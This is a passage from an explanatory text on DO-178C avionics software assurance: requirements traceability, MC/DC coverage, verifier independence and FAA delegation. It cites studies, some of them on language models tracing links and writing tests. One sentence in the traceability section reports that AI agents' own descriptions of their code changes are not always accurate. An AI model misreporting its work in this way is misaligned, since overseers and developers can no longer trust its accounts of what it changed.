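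Automation can make this problem worse if it creates links faster than people consider them. VNVSPEC can scan a project for mentions of a requirement's label and record each one as a verification link. Arief and colleagues warn that its adapters for testing AI models record a pass by default without evaluating the acceptance criteria, so each project has to supply that check itself. But the tool also automatically flags any requirement that needs a test and has none, which would have caught the gap at DRV-1.

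### What studies of traceability have found

*An Analysis of the Requirements Traceability Problem* (Gotel and Finkelstein, 1994) draws on empirical work with more than 100 practitioners. It distinguishes between tracing a requirement forward into the product and tracing it back to its origins, before it was written into a specification. Most of the problems that people blamed on poor traceability arose in tracing requirements back, because practitioners could not find out where a requirement had come from or why it took the form it did.

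DO-178C's six pairs do not fill that gap, because they start at the system requirements. An engineer who follows every link in the table will not find out why SYS-1 sets the threshold at 72 knots. Turco and colleagues addressed this on the AW609 by recording a reason for every requirement.

The best evidence that trace links help people maintain software comes from a controlled experiment by Mäder and Egyed (2015), *Do Developers Benefit from Requirements Traceability When Evolving and Maintaining a Software System?* They gave 71 people real maintenance tasks from two software projects they had not built, with trace links for half of the tasks. Participants sketched their solutions on paper to make the results depend less on programming skill. With links, they worked 24% faster on average and produced 50% more correct solutions. The design makes it reasonable to credit the links for this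 improvement, but the experiment did not measure the effort of creating links and keeping them correct for years.

*Preventing Defects* (Rempel and Mäder, 2016) analysed 24 medium-sized and large open-source projects and found that components with more complete trace links had fewer defects, a statistically significant relationship. The study is observational, so the links may not be the reason for the lower defect counts. Careful developers might both keep better records and write better code. Open-source projects also work under very different rules from avionics suppliers, who must have complete links before approval.

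Developers do not always maintain traceability links well, even where rules require them. *Strategic Traceability for Safety-Critical Projects* (Mäder, Jones and colleagues, 2013) examined material that medical device makers had submitted to the US Food and Drug Administration, and found significant gaps between the traceability that guidance called for and what the companies filed. *When Traceability Goes Awry* (2022) reports that a planned comparison of documents from different phases of a company's development work had to be abandoned because the links between them were missing. The paper advises companies to be selective about which links they maintain and identifies those from requirements to test cases as important, though a developer following DO-178C has less freedom to choose.

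Part of the explanation may be that the people who maintain links often get little from them. *Grand Challenges of Traceability* (2017), a workshop report, describes interviews with 14 engineers in process automation, where companies maintain links carefully to comply with safety standards. Not all of the engineers found the links particularly useful. When workshop participants discussed how and when people update trace links in practice, one answer was "Before certification by an unlucky guy." This is only a remark, but the risk is real, because links reconstructed at the end can satisfy an auditor but come too late to help anyone find a missing test or judge a change during development.

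### Using language models to recover and check links

Researchers have tried for decades to recover missing links automatically, first by matching words and more recently with language models. They measure precision, the share of proposed links that are correct, and recall, the share of true links that the method finds.

Banerjee, Abualhaija and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches*, tested three methods using GPT-5:

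- **Retrieval** first selects the 20 code files whose text most resembles the requirement, and the model then judges each file.
- **Single pass** gives the model the requirement and all the code at once, with an instruction to prefer false alarms to missed links.
- **Debate** has one copy of the model argue for links and another argue against them, and a third decides.

The data come from three standard collections of requirements and code, one each from tourism, healthcare and aerospace. The table gives averages over all three and separate counts for the aerospace collection, Dronology, which has 393 true links.

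| Method | Average precision | Average recall | Dronology: true links missed | Dronology: wrong links proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 43.6% | 42.3% | 298 | 111 |
| Single pass | 17.8% | 80.9% | 119 | 1,225 |
| Debate | 24.5% | 71.0% | 195 | 554 |

Retrieval misses files that use different words from the requirement. In the tourism collection, six files implement a requirement about a tourist leaving feedback on a site, but earlier retrieval methods find only the two whose vocabulary is close to the requirement's. Reading all the code in a single pass avoids this limit but produces many more wrong links. With a more cautious instruction, the single pass had a precision of 43.5%, almost the same as retrieval, and still found more of the links (50.4%).

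Missed links usually take more work to correct than wrong ones. A person can reject a wrong link after reading it, but finding the missed ones requires searching all the pairs the model left out. On Dronology, the single pass cuts the pairs to check from 10,488 to 1,499, but it misses 30% of the true links, far too many for certification. The GPT-5 version in the study dates from August 2025, so newer models may do better.

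Other studies found similar limits. *TraceLLM* (2026) reports recall of roughly 60–70% and concludes that people still need to check the results. *Evaluating the Use of LLMs for Documentation to Code Traceability* (2025) found that models linked documentation to code with high precision but with recall between 47% and 75%. Some links led to code that the documentation mentioned but the supplied files did not include.

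*ReqToCode* (2026) points out that all of these methods work after the code is written. They look for code that seems to match a requirement, but they don't record why someone wrote it. A recovery tool might well link lines 7 and 8 to LLR-4 and hide the leftover bench switch. Recording the reason matters more as AI agents write more software. Banerjee and colleagues note that AI-written code typically lacks explicit links to the requirements or prompts behind it, and that the agents' own descriptions of their changes are not always accurate.

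Models have done better at checking links that already exist, at least in a narrow setting. Niu and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to find the invalid links in their automotive project. Given only a description of the task, it had 22.0% precision and 44.6% recall. When they added the three most similar valid links and the three most similar invalid ones to each question, all labelled by people, precision rose to 95.0% and recall to 93.1%.

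Overall accuracy would have been misleading here. An older model, Claude 2, scored 90.6% without examples by accepting nearly every link, and it caught only 2.5% of the invalid ones. The good result depended on links from the same project that people had already labelled, and that project's requirements followed just four patterns of wording. A team starting a new project would first have to check many links by hand.

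## How tests are derived from requirements and how their coverage is measured

TC-4 in the spoiler controller's trace table is linked to LLR-3, but it would pass no matter what speed threshold the programmer had typed. DO-178C guards against weak tests like this in two steps. Reviewers first check that every requirement has adequate tests (requirements coverage). They then measure how much of the code those tests exercised (structural coverage). If good tests of every requirement leave some code unexercised, something is usually wrong with the tests, the requirements or the code.

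### Why the expected result comes from the requirement

Suppose the programmer typed 27 instead of 72 in line 5 of the spoiler code. A tester working from LLR-3 arms the spoilers, leaves the struts extended, sets the wheel speed to 50 knots and expects OFF. The program outputs ON, so the test fails and the team finds the mistake. A tester working from the code reads `speed > 27`, also sets 50 knots and expects ON. This test passes, so the project's test record seems to confirm the wrong threshold.

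Tests written from the code also can't reveal a missing function. If the programmer had forgotten DRV-1, lines 3–5 would shrink to `C = (speed > 72);`. A tester reading that line could exercise all of it without thinking of a disconnected sensor.

Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001), in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, quote an official clarification of DO-178B that makes both points. It rules that tests written from source code do not meet the standard's objective. Such tests cannot find a requirement that nobody implemented, and people who write them naturally tend to treat the code's actual output as the expected result. DO-178C takes the same position. ("Why the verifier must be independent of the author" covers who may write the tests.)

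Testers also use the requirement to choose inputs. Wherever a program compares a number with a limit, Hayhurst and colleagues recommend three tests: just below the limit, at it and just above it. For LLR-3 these are 71, 72 and 73 knots with the struts extended, and the expected results are OFF, OFF and ON. The test at 71 is needed because the other two would pass if the programmer had typed `speed != 72`.

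### Normal and abnormal inputs, at three levels of testing

DO-178C specifies two kinds of test case. Normal-range tests use valid inputs, including values at the limits. For software that keeps information over time, they also include sequences of inputs. Robustness tests use inputs and conditions that should not occur, such as out-of-range values, missing data, a bad starting state or a calculation that exceeds its time limit. TC-6, which sends a reading of 300 knots and then disconnects the sensor, is a robustness test.

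Dupuy and Leveson (2000), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion on the HETE-2*, describe a fault that testers found by giving abnormal inputs to the attitude control software of a scientific satellite. The software recorded how long the satellite had been in its current operating mode, which should never be negative. When testers made this value negative, the software could move to the next mode before the required delay had passed.

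Developers test at three levels, each of which can find faults that the others miss:

- Low-level tests check one component against its low-level requirements. TC-3, which tries all combinations of the strut switches, is an example.
- Software integration tests check that the components work together. They could reveal that the program sets the deploy command before it updates A, B and C, so that the command always lags one run behind.
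- Hardware/software integration tests run the program on the target computer, mainly against the high-level requirements. They could reveal that the real arming lever sends the opposite signal to the one the programmer assumed, or that the program sometimes needs more than its 20 milliseconds.

A developer need not repeat a test at a lower level if a higher-level test already covers the same requirement and code.

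When the tests are ready, reviewers check that each requirement has test cases and that these include both normal and abnormal inputs. They check high-level requirements at Level D and above, and low-level requirements at Level C and above. Hayhurst and colleagues explain that this check isn't enough on its own, because the requirements may omit some of the program's behaviour or describe it too coarsely, and because tests of what a program should do cannot show that it does nothing else. For example, the program might also respond to a forgotten bench switch.

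### Statement coverage, decision coverage and MC/DC

Structural coverage measures refer to conditions and decisions. A condition is a true-or-false expression with no "and", "or" or "not" in it. A decision is the whole expression built from one or more conditions, whether or not it belongs to an `if` statement. Line 6 of the spoiler code, `deploy = A && (B || C);`, contains one decision with three conditions.

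| Measure | What the tests must do | Required at | Fewest tests for line 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | Run every statement | Levels A, B and C | 1 |
| Decision coverage | Make every decision both true and false | Levels A and B | 2 |
| Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) | Also make every condition both true and false, and show that each can change the decision by itself | Level A | 4 |
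| Multiple condition coverage | Try every combination of conditions | No level | 8 |

Decision coverage and MC/DC also require the tests to exercise every entry and exit point in the program. Levels A to C have an additional structural coverage objective for how components exchange data and call one another. Level D has no structural coverage objectives.

Statement coverage is a weak measure. One test with A, B and C all true runs line 6 and would still pass if the programmer had written `deploy = A;`. Hayhurst and colleagues quote the software testing author Glenford Myers, who called the criterion "so weak that it is generally considered useless". It is mainly useful for finding statements that no test reaches.

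Decision coverage of line 6 needs one test that gives ON and one that gives OFF, such as the first two tests in the next table. The letters in each name give the values of A, B and C, so TTF means the spoilers are armed, both struts are compressed and the wheels are slow. The last column shows the results if the programmer forgot wheel speed and wrote `deploy = A && B;`.

| Test | A: armed | B: struts compressed | C: wheels fast | Expected command | Command from faulty code |
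|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTF | true | true | false | ON | ON |
| FTF | false | true | false | OFF | OFF |
| TFF | true | false | false | OFF | OFF |
| TFT | true | false | true | ON | **OFF** |

The faulty program passes the first two tests, so a team that stopped at decision coverage could miss the mistake. All four tests together achieve MC/DC:

- TTF and FTF differ only in A, and the command changes.
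- TTF and TFF differ only in B, and the command changes.
- TFT and TFF differ only in C, and the command changes.

The third pair requires TFT, which exposes the fault. In service, this fault would keep the spoilers down whenever the wheels had spun up but at least one strut had not compressed.

A decision with *n* separate conditions needs at least *n* + 1 tests for MC/DC and 2ⁿ tests for every combination. With three conditions, MC/DC saves at most four of the eight tests. With 36 conditions, MC/DC needs at least 37 tests, while trying every combination needs about 69 billion, which would take nearly 22 years at 100 tests a second.

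Decisions that large exist but are rare. Hayhurst and colleagues report that the Level A software in five pieces of avionics equipment from 1995 contained 20,256 logical expressions. About 81% had a single condition, so MC/DC required nothing beyond decision coverage for them. Only 42 expressions had 16 or more conditions, and two of those had at least 36.

A set of tests can achieve MC/DC and still miss a serious fault. Suppose the programmer had written `deploy = A && (B != C);`, which deploys the spoilers when exactly one sign of landing is present. All four tests would pass and would achieve MC/DC on this faulty program too. Yet in an ordinary landing, with both struts compressed and the wheels turning fast, the spoilers would stay down. Hayhurst and colleagues note that only a test with both inputs true can distinguish "or" from "exactly one". TC-5 includes that case because its author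 tried all eight combinations.

The definition of MC/DC also causes trouble when a condition appears twice in a decision. `(A && B) || (A && C)` means the same as the decision in line 6, but DO-178C counts each appearance of A as a separate condition, and nobody can change one A while holding the other fixed. Engineers can instead use masking MC/DC, a version in which they work out from the logic whether a condition could have affected the result of each test. Hayhurst and colleagues consider masking MC/DC as good at detecting errors as the stricter version.

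### When the tests leave code unexercised

Suppose the team runs all its spoiler tests, including TC-6, and measures coverage. Line 8 never ran, because `bench_mode` in line 7 was never true. In line 4, `speed >= 0` was never false, because no test sent a negative reading. DO-178C lists four possible reasons for such gaps and specifies a different response to each.

Line 4 is not fully covered because a test is missing. Under DRV-1, a reading below 0 is invalid, so a tester can write TC-7, with the spoilers armed, the struts extended, an input of −10 knots and an expected output of OFF. TC-7 completes the coverage of line 4 but proves little, because C would be false at −10 knots even if the programmer had left out the check.

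Sometimes the code is useful and the requirement is inadequate. The satellite software that Dupuy and Leveson tested ignored voltage readings below 1 volt or above 100 volts and used 28 volts instead. The specification did not mention this check, so testers working from it never tested the check. A developer in this position would write the missing requirement, pass it to the safety engineers if it is derived, and then test it.

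Lines 7 and 8 are extraneous code, which the developer normally removes. The coverage analysis also revealed that the satellite software never called its function for limiting the magnetic torque coils, because another part of the software already limited them. The team concluded that it did not need the function.

Deactivated code is code that the developer included on purpose but that should not run in a particular configuration. For example, a spoiler controller might contain settings for a longer version of the same aircraft. The developer must show that this code cannot run by accident on the shorter aircraft, and must also test it in the configuration that uses it.

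A coverage gap can also reveal an ordinary coding mistake. The satellite's software originally used a single 0 or 1 to record whether its solar paddles were open. The developers later gave each of the four paddles its own bit, so "all open" became 15, but some of the code still compared the value with 1. As a result, one branch never ran, and the software used the wrong figures for the satellite's resistance to turning. The mistake had not shown up in simulations because the right and wrong figures were similar.

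In each of these cases, a tester could have closed the coverage gap by writing a test from the code. For line 8, the tester would turn on `bench_mode`, arm the spoilers and expect ON. The test would pass and coverage would rise, but the dangerous switch would still be in the program. Any test added after the coverage analysis must therefore come from a requirement, as the original tests did.

Measuring coverage can itself affect the software. Many tools insert extra instructions to record which code runs, and these take up time and memory. Engineers therefore usually run the same tests on the unmodified program as well and compare the results. ("When a tool, a proof or an AI model does the checking" covers how developers show that a coverage tool is reliable.)

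### What studies of MC/DC have found

Many developers consider MC/DC a burden. In *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, Hayhurst and Veerhusen report a 1999 survey of the aviation software industry in which more than 75% of respondents said the MC/DC objective was difficult to meet, and about 74% described its cost as substantial or nearly prohibitive. These are opinions, and companies rarely publish the testing data that could confirm or refute them.

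The satellite study by Dupuy and Leveson is a rare source of such data. They tested about 6,000 lines of code, first from the specification alone and then with extra tests to achieve MC/DC. The coverage analysis and extra tests took about 40% of the total testing time. Most of the extra tests passed, but some found errors the first round had missed. A bad magnetometer reading crashed the program, and the failure of one sun sensor made it discard the data from all of them. Discarding the data was sensible for a brief interruption but not for a permanent failure.

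These results are good evidence for measuring structural coverage, but weaker evidence for choosing MC/DC over decision coverage. Dupuy and Leveson describe one problem that decision coverage could have missed, and it would have caused no damage. Decision coverage could have found the solar paddle error, though only because the decision happened to use "or" instead of "and". However, MC/DC took little more effort than decision coverage, since only 11% of the decisions had more than one condition. Dupuy and Leveson caution that one program is not enough to settle the question.

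A developer can make MC/DC easier to achieve by rewriting the code. Line 6 of the spoiler program could become two lines:

```
landed = B || C;
deploy = A && landed;
```

The program behaves exactly as before, but the coverage analysis now treats each line separately. The tests FTF, FFT, TFF and TTT achieve MC/DC on both. If the programmer had typed `B && C` by mistake in the first line, all four tests would still pass. FTF and FFT exercise the faulty line, but the spoilers are not armed in either test, so the command is OFF whatever the value of `landed`, an effect engineers call masking. The original four tests, TTF, FTF, TFF and TFT, would expose the mistake.

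Rajan, Whalen and Heimdahl (2008), in *The Effect of Program and Model Structure on MC/DC Test Adequacy Coverage*, measured how program structure affects MC/DC in six realistic avionics systems. They generated tests that achieved the highest possible MC/DC on a version of each program with its decisions split up, then ran the same tests on a version with the decisions combined. Coverage was 29.5% lower on average in the combined version, and in one system it fell from 100% to 13.6%.

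In a follow-up with four avionics systems, *The Effect of Program and Model Structure on the Effectiveness of MC/DC*, Gay, Rajan and colleagues (2016) found that the difference also affects how many faults the tests detect. When run on the combined version, tests generated from the split version detected 18% to 99% fewer faults than tests generated from the combined version. The combined version needed about 2 to 17 times as many tests. Programmers often split decisions to make code readable, but needing fewer tests also gives a company a financial reason to do it. Gay and colleagues recommend measuring MC/DC on the combined form, whichever form the developer prefers to maintain.

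A further risk is that tests generated automatically to achieve coverage may find fewer faults than random tests. *The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation* (Gay, Staats and colleagues, 2015) compared tests that a tool generated solely to achieve coverage with equally large sets of random tests, on four avionics systems, a model of a spacecraft docking and two parts of an infusion pump. When the testers checked only the program's outputs, the tests generated for MC/DC found fewer deliberately inserted faults than the random tests on three of the four avionics systems. The generated tests found more on the docking system, because random inputs seldom produced the combinations of events that activate much of its behaviour.

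The researchers also had versions of the infusion pump software with real faults. In the part that manages prescriptions, a median of 27.3% of random tests revealed a fault, compared with 1.8% of the tests generated for MC/DC. The MC/DC tests were short and changed few inputs, so the effects of a fault often did not reach an output before the test ended. Many of the real faults were also omissions, and measuring how much of the existing code the tests exercise cannot reveal missing code.

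Rushby's *Scientific Certification* gives an example of how a generated test can satisfy a target without testing much. Some autopilots work in pairs. The active one follows complex rules about when to enter roll mode, while the one on standby copies its partner. If an engineer asks a tool for a test that enters roll mode, the tool may put the autopilot on standby and have its partner signal it to switch, which reaches roll mode without testing the complex rules.

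Defenders of MC/DC reply that these experiments misuse it, because coverage is a way to judge tests, not to generate them. Hayhurst and colleagues object to the phrase "MC/DC testing" for this reason. Rushby adds that the purpose at this stage is assurance, not debugging, so engineers should not expect to find errors. He also reports a view that the real benefit of MC/DC is to force developers to write detailed requirements. For example, to cover `speed >= 0` legitimately, someone must first have written a requirement about negative readings.

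The 2015 experiment partly supports this reply. When Gay and colleagues used coverage to select from randomly generated tests, the selected sets found up to 13% more faults than random sets of the same size. On several systems, though, the selection made no clear difference.

The reply describes the rule correctly, but the rule is hard to enforce because a finished test does not show whether its author started from the requirement or from the code, and a link to a requirement is easy to add afterwards. Gay and colleagues think some companies will inevitably generate tests to reach the coverage target, because doing so is cheaper. So 100% coverage is good evidence only if reviewers have also checked that the tests test the requirements soundly.

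### Tests written by language models

Language models can write tests quickly, but most methods for using them start from the code. *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025) reviewed 20 methods in which a model supplies the expected results and found that 75% of them included the program under test in the prompt.

*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) measured what happens when that program contains a bug. The researchers asked 11 models, all from 2025 or earlier, to write tests for 318 sections of code with real bugs from Java projects. Some tests asserted the bug, passing on the faulty code and failing on the corrected code. Others exposed it, with the opposite results. Most did neither. The researchers also gave the models a description of what the code was meant to do, which the models themselves had written after reading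 the faulty version.

| What the model received | Tests that asserted the bug | Tests that exposed the bug |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty code | 3.84% | 2.98% |
| Faulty code and the description | 3.80% | 3.17% |
| The description only | 2.69% | 4.50% |
| Corrected code | 0.46% | 8.51% |

In one case, code meant to compare two pieces of text wrongly treated identical text as different if it was stored in two different formats. A model that read this code wrote a test requiring the wrong answer. Models that wrote the most tests exposing bugs when given corrected code also tended to write the most tests requiring buggy behavior when given faulty code, so being better at understanding code did not prevent this mistake.

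Adding a description made little difference when the code stayed in view but helped considerably when the code was removed, even though the models had written the description from the faulty code. A requirement written before the code should work even better, though the experiment did not test this.

In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) found a similar problem in larger projects. They took 145 changes to three scientific and data-analysis programs and inserted faults that the projects' own tests did not catch. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to write tests for the changed code. Between 8% and 17% of its tests treated the faulty behaviour as correct, and only 2.4% to 4.8% exposed the fault. In one case, the fault reversed a check for a missing setting, so an ordinary request produced an error, and the model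 wrote a test that required that error.

Test-generation tools often make this worse because they keep only tests that pass. According to *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), a tool at Meta rejects any generated test that does not build, does not pass consistently or adds no coverage. A test that exposes a fault in the current code fails, so such a filter discards it, while a test that expects the faulty behaviour can stay. When Charoosaei and colleagues carried the faults and tests from their experiment forward through each project's later changes, 83% to 91% of the tests that expected faulty behaviour still did so at the end. If a developer corrects such a fault, the test fails, and the developer may wrongly conclude that the correction is the problem.

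Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) examined more than 100,000 tests written by language models in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*. When the code was correct and the tests were meant to catch mistakes in later changes, some coverage measures helped show which models wrote better tests. When the code might already be faulty, coverage did not reliably indicate whether the tests would find existing bugs.

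*Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution* (2026) found that models do not always follow the code they read. The researchers altered the behaviour of existing programs and asked models to write new tests. About a third of the tests failed on the altered program, and more than 99% of those passed on the original. The researchers attribute this to the models relying on patterns remembered from training. Remembered patterns could help a model test a well-known program, but it cannot remember the correct behaviour of a new flight controller.

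A developer following DO-178C could avoid much of the problem by giving the model the requirement but not the code. Some early evidence suggests that this works. In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026), five models wrote expected results for ten real bugs from plain-language requirements, without seeing the code. Their answers agreed more closely with the requirements than with the program. Ten bugs is a small sample, and the researchers wrote each requirement after comparing the faulty code with the corrected version, so they already knew what each one had to specify.

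Models may also struggle with the decisions for which MC/DC matters most. *AI-Driven Test Case Generation from Natural Language Requirements* (2026) describes a benchmark in which older models wrote tests from 25 requirements. Their tests achieved lower MC/DC as the conditions in the requirements interacted more. A Level A developer could use such tests as a first draft, measure their coverage, and go back to the requirements to fill the gaps.

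## Why the verifier must be independent of the author

The programmer of the spoiler controller might read "greater than 72 knots" in LLR-3 as "at least 72 knots" and type `speed >= 72`. If the same programmer writes the test at 72 knots, they will expect ON, and the faulty code will pass. Taking the expected result from the requirement does not help, because the programmer misreads it both times. A second person who reads the requirement correctly will expect OFF, and the test will fail.

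### What DO-178C counts as independent

Under DO-178C, verification is independent when someone other than an item's developer verifies it, or when a tool does the equivalent. Pothon notes that revision C added this definition to the verification chapter because revision B had not made it clear enough there.

The definition leaves room for dispute about how separate two people must be. In 2006 the Certification Authorities Software Team (CAST), an international group of regulators, issued a position paper on the subject, CAST-26. Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* still refers developers to it, although CAST papers were never official policy and the group has not met since 2016. A discussion paper in DO-248C, the companion volume of supporting information, now covers the same subject. LDRA's *Safety Assurance Through Independent Verification*, a white paper from a company that sells testing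 tools, summarizes its main points:

- The verifier need not work for a different company or report to a different manager.
- The person who writes tests from the low-level requirements must not be the person who wrote the code from them.
- The code's author may write tests from the high-level requirements, because developing those requirements is generally more collaborative.
- If the software reads its settings from a separate data file, one person creates the file, another verifies it, and a third checks that the verification was done properly.

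The rule applies to each item separately, so two programmers who work side by side can each write one component and verify the other's. The programmer who misread LLR-3 could still write a test of HLR-1 that expects the same wrong result at 72 knots, but someone else would have to write the low-level test that exposes the mistake.

### How many objectives require it

Sources differ on how many objectives require independence at Levels A to D. One count is 30, 18, 5 and 2, while Rapita Systems gives 33, 21, 8 and 5. The lower figures are the sum of the standard's verification objectives that require independence and its quality assurance objectives, all of which require it.

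| Software level | Verification objectives | Quality assurance objectives | Total | Rapita Systems' count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 5 | 30 | 33 |
| B | 13 | 5 | 18 | 21 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| D | 0 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

Rapita Systems' count is three higher at every level. Holloway and Graydon show that DO-178C has three objectives for dealing with the certification authority, the same three from Level D to Level A, and the higher count probably includes them. The lower count is better to use because these objectives concern reaching agreement with the authority and giving it evidence, so there is nothing for a second person to verify.

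At Levels C and D, programmers may review their own code and write all of its tests. Level B requires a separate person to check, among other things, that the requirements comply with the requirements above them, that the code complies with its low-level requirements, and that the tests reached the required structural coverage. Level A also requires a separate person to check the software architecture, the test procedures and results, and MC/DC. Even at Level A, an author may check the trace links and decide whether a requirement is verifiable.

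DO-178C requires more organisational separation for quality assurance, whose staff check that the project followed its approved plans. They attend some reviews, watch tests and sometimes repeat them. Rapita Systems explains that no other part of the company may overrule them when they find a problem, and advises that they should not report to engineering managers. They are therefore better protected from pressure than the people who check the code.

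Nobody appears to have measured how many more errors developers find because of the independence rules. When Holloway and Graydon looked for a reason for independence to include in their assurance case, they could only repeat DO-248C's assertion that it may be effective.

### Stronger forms of separation

Outside civil aviation, some customers hire a second organisation to check critical software. The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, part of a 1993 assessment of the space shuttle's software, divides independence into three kinds:

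- **Technical independence** means that the verifiers took no part in development and form their own understanding of the problem. They use their own tools, or run extra tests on any they share with the developers.
- **Managerial independence** means that a separate organisation decides what to examine, how and when. Ideally it reports its findings to the developers and the system's managers at the same time.
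- **Financial independence** means that the developers' organisation does not control the verifiers' budget, so it cannot stop an investigation by moving the money elsewhere.

IEEE 1012, a general standard for verification and validation, uses the same three kinds. The National Academies found four arrangements in use:

| Arrangement | Who verifies | Independence |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | An outside team reporting to a part of the customer's organisation not involved in development | Technical, managerial and financial |
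| Modified | A separate company, directed and paid by the same office as the developer | Some technical and managerial |
| Internal | A team in the developer's company under different management | Some technical and managerial |
| Embedded | A team working alongside the developers under the same management | None in the strict sense |

The US Navy used the classical arrangement for its Trident submarines, with one naval laboratory developing software and another verifying it. DO-178C would accept the embedded arrangement for verifying Level A software, although the National Academies committee wrote that it "can only barely be thought of as independent". The committee warned that embedded verifiers face pressure from their colleagues and may unconsciously approve the group's bad decision.

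The US Air Force told the committee that outside verifiers had found errors everyone else would have missed, but that the further a team was from the daily work, the later its findings arrived. Late findings are more expensive to act on, and by then the developers may have built more code on top of the error.

NASA adopted independent verification widely after the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986. The inquiry criticised the lack of independent oversight, although software did not cause the accident, and later reviews recommended outside verification for shuttle software and all future crewed missions. *The Role of Independent V&V In Upstream Software Development Processes* (Easterbrook, 1996) describes how this worked on the space station. The developers had written the rules for recovering from communication faults as long English sentences full of "and" and "or". Analysts from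 the verification contractor turned these rules into tables, then into a formal model, and used a tool to search for contradictions.

The tool found combinations of faults for which the requirements specified more than one recovery action. The rules worked only if the software tested the conditions in the order they appeared on the page, but the requirements did not specify that order. The analysts recommended that the developers use tables too, but did not give them the model to use in place of the original requirements. Doing so would have made the analysts part-authors of the requirements and less independent when they checked them again.

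Easterbrook also reports that documents changed while the analysts were examining them and that contact with the developers was limited. If the developers rejected a finding because correcting it would be expensive, the analysts could take it to higher management, but each step could add months. Senior managers often knew little about software, so the analysts had to explain a technical risk while the developers could simply point to the cost.

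Independent verification of shuttle software cost about $3.2 million a year, compared with around $700 million for a single mission. A few studies concluded that independent verification paid for itself several times over by finding errors early, but Easterbrook says those studies had serious methodological difficulties, and NASA had no accepted way to measure how well a particular contract was working. He thought the relationship between the developer, the customer and the verifier mattered most, which makes the benefit hard to predict from an organisation chart.

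IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, links separation to risk in a different way. It requires a functional safety assessment, which is an overall judgement of whether the system is safe enough, and sets the minimum independence of whoever makes that judgement:

| Safety integrity level | Minimum independence of the assessor |
|---|---|
| 1 | A person outside the work |
| 2 | A person or a separate department |
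| 3 | A separate department or a separate organisation |
| 4 | A separate organisation |

At levels 2 and 3, the choice depends on factors such as how complex and novel the design is. A company making a familiar product can use the less independent assessor.

Railway practice combines this outside assessment with separate roles inside the project. Under EN 50128, the long-standing European standard for railway software, the person who writes a component may not test, verify or validate it at levels 3 and 4. The validator at those levels may not report to the project manager, who has a deadline to meet. An assessor from outside the project then judges the result. DO-178C has no equivalent to this assessor, partly because the aviation authority makes the final judgement.

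### Who judges the developer's evidence

Regulators cannot wait until the end of a project to discover that a developer misunderstood DO-178C. In the 1990s they found that many projects were not complying with DO-178B and that authorities differed widely in how they assessed them. CAST responded with four standard reviews, which engineers call stages of involvement:

1. The planning review examines whether the developer's plans and standards would meet the objectives if the team followed them. It is usually done from documents alone.
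2. The development review examines the requirements, design and code, and the links between them.
3. The verification review examines the tests, their results and their coverage.
4. The certification review examines the finished evidence and any problems still open.

According to Rapita Systems, authorities generally expect a project to pass each review before moving on. A developer who changes the verification method after the planning review has to renegotiate it.

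The reviewer is not always a government employee. US law has long allowed the FAA to delegate certification work to private individuals, many of them engineers who work for the manufacturer and examine its evidence on the FAA's behalf. Since 2005 the FAA has also been able to authorize a whole unit inside a company, under Organization Designation Authorization. The unit's members can find that a design complies with a rule, but the manufacturer pays their salaries.

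The main argument for delegation is practical. In March 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the US Senate that doing all certification work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion. Manufacturers' engineers also know their own products, and delegating routine findings lets the regulator's specialists concentrate on what is new or dangerous.

Critics reply that these engineers have two employers with different interests. The US House transportation committee (2020), which investigated two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, obtained a 2016 survey of Boeing employees who held delegated authority. Of those who answered, 39% had perceived undue pressure and 29% feared consequences if they reported it. The FAA had more control under the older system, because it chose individual engineers and they reported to it directly. Under the newer one, companies chose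 and managed the members of their units. Delegation can also weaken the regulator's expertise, leaving it less able to judge the work it has handed over.

Congress kept delegation but tightened it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Under the Act:

- The FAA must approve people newly chosen for these units, starting in 2022.
- The FAA assigns its own specialists to advise unit members, which gives them a direct contact outside the company.
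- Supervisors who interfere with a unit member's work for the FAA face civil penalties.
- The FAA must review the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave before it delegates findings on critical design features.

The Act also set up an expert panel, which reported on Boeing in February 2024. The panel found that reorganising Boeing's unit had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation but not removed them. Managers could still affect a member's salary or place in the order of layoffs. In May 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's authorization for three years. That September it again let Boeing issue some airworthiness certificates for individual 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, a task the FAA had taken back in 2019 and 2022. The reforms give the FAA more say over who does the delegated work, but the people doing it still depend on the manufacturer for their careers.

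### How separate people make the same mistake

A verifier who is protected from pressure can still miss what the author missed. The best-known evidence comes from research on N-version programming, in which several teams separately write the same program and a computer compares their outputs. If the versions fail independently, two versions that each fail once in 1,000 runs will fail together once in a million runs.

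John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). They asked 27 students, 9 at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each to write their own program from the same specification, and told them not to discuss the work with each other. The program read a set of radar points, checked 15 conditions, and produced 241 true-or-false outputs, including the final decision on whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile.

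Each version had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers accepted it. They used a different set of tests for each version to avoid filtering out the same faults from every version. They then ran all 27 versions on one million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a reference program. A version failed on an input if any of its 241 outputs was wrong.

Most versions were good. Six never failed, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and the worst was right on about 99%. But the failures overlapped:

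| Versions failing on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |
| **Total** | **1,255** |

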